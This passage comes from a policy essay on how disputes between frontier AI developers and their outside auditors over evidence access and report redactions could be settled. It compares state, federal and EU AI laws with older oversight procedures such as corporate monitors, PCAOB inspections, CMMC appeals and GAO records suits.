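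The neutral's main test should be whether the harm the developer has named outweighs what readers would lose with the best substitute wording. If the sides disagree only about that wording, the neutral could use final-offer arbitration. The neutral should have no power to soften a conclusion. In rare cases the conclusion itself is the secret, for instance that a company has found a far cheaper way to train its models. The public version would then state that a conclusion is missing, and the full version would go to the board committee.

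A good redaction marker gives the length of the missing text, the type of reason for removing it, the conclusion that depends on it, and whether the neutral approved the cut. Auditors have provided simpler versions without trouble. After METR published its 2025 report on GPT-5, its researcher Lucas Sato posted an online comment listing the redactions, which were details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The comment gave readers the information they needed, though they shouldn't have to look for it in a comment thread.

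Since the report comes out without the disputed passages, a developer could still gain by contesting everything. To discourage this, the developer should pay the neutral's fee for each request that fails, and the report should state how many requests the neutral rejected. If the developer plans to release a model before the tenth day, the neutral should rule first on any passage that bears on the release.

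Redactions should also expire. If the harm from publishing a training method starts at eight times the benefit to readers and halves every six months, while the benefit stays the same, the two are equal after three halvings, or 18 months. If the benefit shrinks too, the wait is longer. The confidentiality terms that OpenAI published in 2025 expire after two years for most information but last indefinitely for trade secrets. A better rule would require the developer to give a new justification for withholding a trade secret after a year.

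### The cost of one mistaken release

Developers can reasonably object that a single mistake by a neutral is enough to leak dangerous information. If a neutral wrongly restores 2% of dangerous passages, and a report contains ten of them, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. A company that publishes several such reports a year should expect a leak before long.

The contract can reduce the risk by setting different rules for passages that would help attackers and passages that would help rivals. It could require three neutrals to agree before the auditor may publish a passage that would help someone attack a model or build a weapon. If each neutral has the same 2% error rate and errs independently, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the report falls below one in 10,000. In practice, neutrals would sometimes make the same mistakes, so the chance would be higher, though still well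 under 18%.

Requiring all three neutrals to agree before restoring a passage keeps more harmless text redacted. If each neutral, deciding independently, would correctly restore a harmless passage 90% of the time, all three would agree to do so only 73% of the time. Readers would then lose more than a quarter of the harmless passages caught by this rule, compared with a tenth if one neutral decided. That loss is acceptable for instructions on how to defeat a safeguard, because readers can judge how serious the fault is without them.

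It would not be justified for ordinary trade secrets. If a rival learns that a shortage of chips is holding up a company's research, the company loses some of its lead, but nobody else is in immediate danger and the information soon goes out of date. One neutral is enough for that kind of passage. McCandlish's argument falls between the two, because a training method that speeds up every lab could add to the danger for everyone. A developer that relies on this argument should have to show the neutral how a competitor would use the particular passage, which would be far easier for a chart of training methods than for a rounded rate of progress.

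## Regulators and courts as the final step

Even after a neutral rules for the auditor, the developer may ignore the ruling and withhold the log. If the audit rests only on a contract, the auditor then has to sue for breach. If a law requires the audit, a regulator may be able to fine the developer or order it to comply. Someone must then make the final decision, but most of the AI laws passed by December 2026 don't specify who.

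### State laws

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York do not. The requirement covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

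Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for this, but may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions".

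The two sides will probably argue about what is "reasonably necessary" and which redactions are "appropriate", and the law names nobody to decide. It sets no deadline for replying or giving access, and it provides no appeal. It entitles the auditor to "materials" but not to interviews with staff, which Chiodo considered more useful than documents.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million of revenue in under an hour. The law's list of violations includes failing to have an audit performed as the law requires, but it doesn't include refusing to give the auditor access. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the law requires. That argument is sound, since the duty to give access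 is in the same subsection, but no court has ruled on it.

An Illinois auditor that is refused a log would complain to the Attorney General's office, which might need months to investigate and sue. The report would be out long before then. The auditor could also sue under its own contract, because the law leaves other legal remedies in place. Its best option would usually be to publish the refusal. The law only requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, so the contract should also require it to describe what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

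The Attorney General would have even more trouble with redactions. The developer is only required to send the state the redacted report, so officials may have to judge whether a redaction is excessive without reading the redacted text, unless they obtain the full report through an investigation. The law protects employees who report dangers to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but its protection doesn't cover reports to the auditor.

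New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to comply with the framework it publishes. It gives those third parties no right of access. New York's Attorney General enforces the act, and California's Attorney General enforces that state's *SB 53*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the RAISE Act expressly bars private lawsuits under it, while SB 53 has no comparable wording.

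These laws can still help an auditor indirectly. If a developer's framework promises a yearly outside audit with full access to logs, refusing that access violates the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid this risk by promising very little. New York and Illinois also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that presents a disclaimer of opinion as an endorsement.

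### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before a House committee. The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed auditor to assess whether their precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

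An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these auditors after finding that they are independent of the AI industry. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give auditors a strong reason to resist pressure to soften a finding. They might also report every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

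The bill would let licensed auditors see records and systems and question staff. The developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules, and the audit report would have to describe any material limit on access. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The auditor could refer the refusal to the US Attorney General, who could also ask a court to order access. These provisions are far stronger than the Illinois law, but the bill sets no deadline for the Attorney General and doesn't itself let the auditor go to court.

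The bill also changes the developer's right to reply. The auditor would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix the problems, and the auditor would have 7 days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary would have that opinion by day 30. This timetable gives the developer little chance to press for changes before the regulator sees the findings. However, the regulator might read a mistaken finding before the developer can correct it, unless the auditor has already checked the facts with the developer.

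The Under Secretary wouldn't have to decide who is right. The closest thing to an appeal is a power to order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. That would work well for a disputed failure rate, but it wouldn't resolve a dispute over access to a log if the second auditor were refused the log too.

Under the bill, the developer publishes the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the full text in private. The bill gives the auditor no right to request this review, though the auditor knows best what is missing and should at least be able to ask.

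### Blocking a model before or after a court hearing

The FRONTIER Act and a rival draft from Anthropic differ most on what happens when an auditor finds an imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model with a provisional order that would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to rule. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but filing the case wouldn't pause the order.

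Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The model would therefore stay in use during the case unless the court acted at once.

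Anthropic's approach protects developers from a government that uses safety as a pretext. That danger is real, and Hashim writes that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act handles the danger better because its provisional order expires automatically after 45 days. A developer could lose six weeks of sales to a mistaken order, but a mistaken delay under Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model running until the court rules.

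Anthropic's draft also has no licensing, so evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Both bills would override state rules on outside audits, so the Illinois audits might never begin. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has another default rule, which lets a developer release its model if the government's evaluator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the blueprint's most important requirements, including outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. An evaluator without settled methods is likely to miss deadlines, so this rule would often leave the release decision to the developer.

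Connecticut is trying out licensing on a smaller scale. Weil reports that the state will approve up to five private verifiers in a multiyear pilot. Their certificates would help a developer defend itself in court but wouldn't fully protect it from liability.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an appeal procedure for decisions by "notified bodies", the organisations that certify certain high-risk AI systems, including some facial recognition systems. The Act doesn't set a deadline for the appeal or specify whether the appeal suspends the decision. General-purpose models don't need these certificates, so the procedure doesn't help a frontier developer that disagrees with its auditor.

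Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if these aren't enough to judge compliance, to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The request must set a deadline and state the possible fine for refusing access, which is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

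Before fining the developer, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to answer. The developer then has about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A full case can take years, but under the EU treaties a challenge doesn't suspend the decision, though a judge can order a suspension if the circumstances require it.

The Act gives an outside auditor no procedure for complaining about its client. If a developer withheld a log, the auditor could tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and the Office could demand the log or run its own test. The auditor might never learn the result. The Office's authority is the strongest public power over frontier developers now in force, but it helps only if the Commission chooses to use it. The Digital Services Act case against X showed how long the Commission can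 take.

The AI Office is also deciding which evaluators to trust. The Office presented a scoring system to 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need the right skills and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office hasn't announced a way to contest a low score. It should, because a small auditor could lose most of its work as a result of one.

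| | What the auditor can see | Who can act on a refusal | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The Attorney General, by suing for a penalty | None |
| New York and California | Whatever its contract allows | The Attorney General, if the refusal breaks the developer's own framework | None |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Records, systems and staff | The US Attorney General, by suing for daily penalties or a court order | None for access, 30 days for redactions |
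| EU AI Act | Whatever its contract allows | The Commission, by demanding access itself | The Commission sets a date for access |

None of these sets a deadline for ruling on an auditor's request for evidence. Four older American systems show what a procedure for these rulings could look like and who gains from delay under each.

### Corporate monitors

A company that settles a criminal case with the US Justice Department may have to accept a monitor, an outsider who spends a year or more inside the company checking that it has changed. Monitoring of this kind is the closest existing equivalent to embedded assessment, except that the company agrees to it to avoid prosecution.

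The monitor recommends improvements in reports to the company and the department. Under many foreign-bribery settlements, the company has 60 days to object to a recommendation as too costly, impractical or otherwise inadvisable, and must propose another way to achieve the same aim. The company and the monitor then have 30 or 45 days to agree. If they can't, the company consults the department, which can consider both sides' reasons when it decides whether the company has kept its promises. In the meantime, the company doesn't have to adopt the contested recommendation.

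An objection therefore suspends the recommendation, and 105 days can pass before the department hears about it. That delay is tolerable for a new compliance policy, but not for access to a log. The procedure still works reasonably well, because a company that objects to everything runs a serious risk that the department will extend the settlement or prosecute.

Judges can appoint monitors too. In October 2013, a federal judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department official, to monitor Apple for two years after finding that it had conspired to raise the price of e-books. Apple objected to Bromwich's fees and his requests to interview senior executives, and asked the courts to suspend his work while it appealed. The judge refused in January 2014. An appeals court paused the work for about three weeks, then let it resume and clarified what he could ask for.

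The appeals court finally ruled against Apple in May 2015. If the pause had lasted until then, Bromwich would have lost about 16 months of a 24-month appointment. The brief pause shows how a court can consider an urgent objection without letting the appeal take up most of the time set aside for the audit.

### An audit firm that disputes its inspection report

When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects an audit firm, the firm can comment on the draft report. If it still disagrees with the final version, it has 30 days under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to ask the SEC for a review. The firm can also ask for a review if the board decides that the firm failed to fix a criticised weakness within 12 months.

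Under the SEC's rules, the commission has 30 days to decide whether to review a case and another 75 to finish the review, though it can take longer. The firm's request for review normally keeps the contested passages out of the published report while the SEC considers it. The firm can't challenge the SEC's decision in court.

This can take 135 days from the final report to the SEC's answer. The pause covers only the disputed passages, and it suits criticism that could ruin a firm's reputation if it proved wrong. It would suit an AI audit less well, because if a disputed passage reported a weak safeguard on a model already in use, readers would need the warning during those 135 days. A developer's request for a review should therefore keep secrets out of the report without holding back criticism.

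The lack of a further appeal is worth copying. A developer that loses before a specialised regulator has already had a chance to respond to a draft and has had an official review, so a third hearing would mostly add delay.

### Appeals in defence cybersecurity

Many US defence contractors that handle sensitive information need a certificate under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification scheme (CMMC). For a typical certificate, a private assessment firm checks 110 security requirements. If the contractor fails one, it can offer new evidence during the assessment and for 10 business days afterwards, as long as the assessor hasn't delivered the final report.

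A contractor that thinks the assessor made a mistake or behaved unethically can appeal to the assessment firm. If that fails, it can appeal to the scheme's accreditation body, a private non-profit called the Cyber AB, whose decision is final. The Defense Department wrote the rules but doesn't hear these appeals. Its regulation requires assessment firms to have a "time-bound" appeals process but doesn't set a number of days.

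The contractor has no certificate while the appeal is pending, and it can't win the contract without one. It therefore wants the quickest possible answer, whereas an AI developer has reason to delay in most disputes about access. A law could make the developer want a quick answer too by requiring a completed audit before release. The law would then need to set firm deadlines for the auditor and the appeal body, because a slow appeal could keep a safe product off the market.

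Letting a private body make the final decision works here partly because the government wrote the list of requirements, so the Cyber AB only has to decide whether an assessor applied them properly. An appeal body for AI audits would often have to decide what "adequate" protection means without a comparable list.

### Suing for records

GAO can take a federal agency to court for withholding records. It must first ask in writing, and the agency has 20 days to hand over the record or explain its refusal. If GAO is not satisfied, it can report the refusal to the President, Congress and the Attorney General, and it can sue after 20 more days. The President or the budget director can prevent the lawsuit by certifying that the records are of an exempt kind, such as internal deliberations, and that releasing them would substantially impair the government's work.

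GAO has sued for records only once. It asked for information about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney in 2001, and sued in February 2002. A judge dismissed the case that December, holding that the head of GAO had suffered no personal injury that would justify a lawsuit. GAO didn't appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 to confirm GAO's right to sue, but the law may not remove the judge's objection, which was constitutional.

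The agency keeps the records throughout, so a threat to sue puts little time pressure on it. The 20-day steps are still useful because they force the agency to give a reason and tell Congress about the refusal. A private AI auditor might find it easier than GAO to get a court to hear its case, since it would be enforcing its own contract, but it would have much less money for lawyers.

| Procedure | Who has the last word | Time | During the dispute |
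|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department monitor | The department, when it judges compliance | Up to 105 days before the department is consulted, then no deadline | The company can leave the recommendation aside |
| Inspection of an audit firm | The SEC | Up to 135 days, or longer if the SEC extends it | The contested passages stay unpublished |
| CMMC | A private accreditation body | No number of days in the regulation | The contractor has no certificate |
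| GAO request for records | A federal court | 40 days before GAO can sue, then months or years | The agency keeps the records |

Only CMMC makes the audited organisation bear the consequences of delay. The other procedures can be slower because the company or agency can't leave. A six-week AI audit would be over before any of the three public procedures reached a decision, so a regulator or court can't be the only place to take a dispute.

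### A public or a private last word

A court can fine a company that disobeys it or hold its executives in contempt, while a private neutral can only rule that the company has broken its contract. Officials also answer to legislatures and judges for their decisions. If they publish their reasons, a ruling on what "reasonably necessary" means in one audit can settle the same dispute in later audits.

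Research on other industries gives some support for giving public bodies this role. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems and found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where risks are severe, checking is costly and the information is sensitive, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, while private auditors handle governance and security under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. They describe who audits in each industry but don't measure how well the audits work, so the pattern alone doesn't show that regulators make better decisions.

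The case for giving regulators and courts the final decision assumes that officials will use their powers promptly and for the right reasons. The Illinois Attorney General has no duty to act on an auditor's complaint and may not have staff who can read a training log. Political leaders can also change policy, as in 2025, when the Justice Department narrowed its use of corporate monitors and ended some appointments early. Accountability to elected leaders doesn't help much if those leaders want the model released or want to punish its developer.

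A private body can avoid some of these problems. It can appoint people who understand training runs, have them start the same week, and keep them in place after an election. But the evidence on repeat players in arbitration, and the ties between AI auditors and developers, suggest that a private body would find it harder to stay independent of developers than to act quickly. It can also order only what the contract or the law allows.

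Both sides of the argument are compatible with dividing decisions between a private neutral and a public authority. The neutral is better at deciding within days whether an auditor needs a particular log, while the authority is better at interpreting the law, imposing penalties and removing a biased neutral from the list. It is harder to connect the two processes without letting the losing party restart the dispute.

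### A quick ruling with a later review

A law could require every audit contract to name a neutral person who rules on access disputes within five working days. The ruling would apply at once, and either side would have ten days to ask the regulator to review it. The ruling would stay in force during the review, but an order to disclose something like a model's weights would have to wait for the regulator's decision.

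The regulator would also have to enforce the ruling in the meantime. In UK construction, courts make the loser comply before they hear the full dispute. An AI law could have the same effect by treating failure to follow a neutral's ruling as a refusal of access. Combined with the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty of up to $1 million, that would make it expensive to ignore the neutral throughout a six-week audit. The regulator would only need to check that a valid ruling existed and that the developer hadn't followed it.

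This would also keep the regulator's workload manageable. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors bring 20 disputes a year and the regulator reviews only three of them, after neutrals have ruled. A small office could plausibly write careful decisions on three cases a year, but is much less likely to manage 20. Auditors would also wait less. If the regulator decided all 20 disputes in 60 days each, auditors would wait a combined 1,200 days. If neutrals decided each one in five days, the combined wait would be 100 days, and the regulator's later reviews would add nothing to it as long as the rulings stayed in force during review.

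In the United States, the Constitution might also require the later review, because Congress can't give a private body unsupervised power over other companies. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, from expelling a firm called Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that expulsion without prior review probably gave FINRA too much power, because it could put the firm out of business before the SEC could act. It let FINRA's proceedings continue. An order to show two vetted auditors a log is far less drastic, but a private neutral's order to halt a release might meet the same objection.

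Regulators and courts should review only the record the neutral had, and allow new evidence only if the party couldn't have produced it earlier. Otherwise, a developer could withhold its best evidence from the neutral and save it for the review.

### When the developer can leave

The embedded assessments of 2026 are voluntary, so no regulator enforces them. If the contract lets the developer end the audit at will, it can do so in response to an unwelcome ruling. If leaving breaks the contract, a court might award damages, but courts seldom order two organisations to keep working together. The damages might also be tiny, since an unpaid auditor such as Transluce would have no lost fee to claim.

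A contract can make leaving slower and more visible. It could require the developer to give 30 days' notice and keep providing access during that time. In a six-week audit, a developer that gave notice on the first day would still have to cooperate for 30 of the 42 days. Any dispute already before a neutral would continue to a ruling. Arbitration clauses usually survive the end of a contract, but the contract should state that its faster procedures do too. The auditor's right to publish would also have to survive.

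A developer may refuse these terms, or refuse the audit altogether if the terms are too strict. That is a reason to start with a short notice period, but not to omit it. If the right to publish ends when the developer leaves, the developer has a reason to leave as soon as the findings look bad.

The developer could also write the audit into its published safety framework, including a promise to follow the neutral's rulings. In California and New York, breaking that promise could lead to a penalty even though neither state requires an audit. The developer could still amend the framework, but if the change were material, New York would require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
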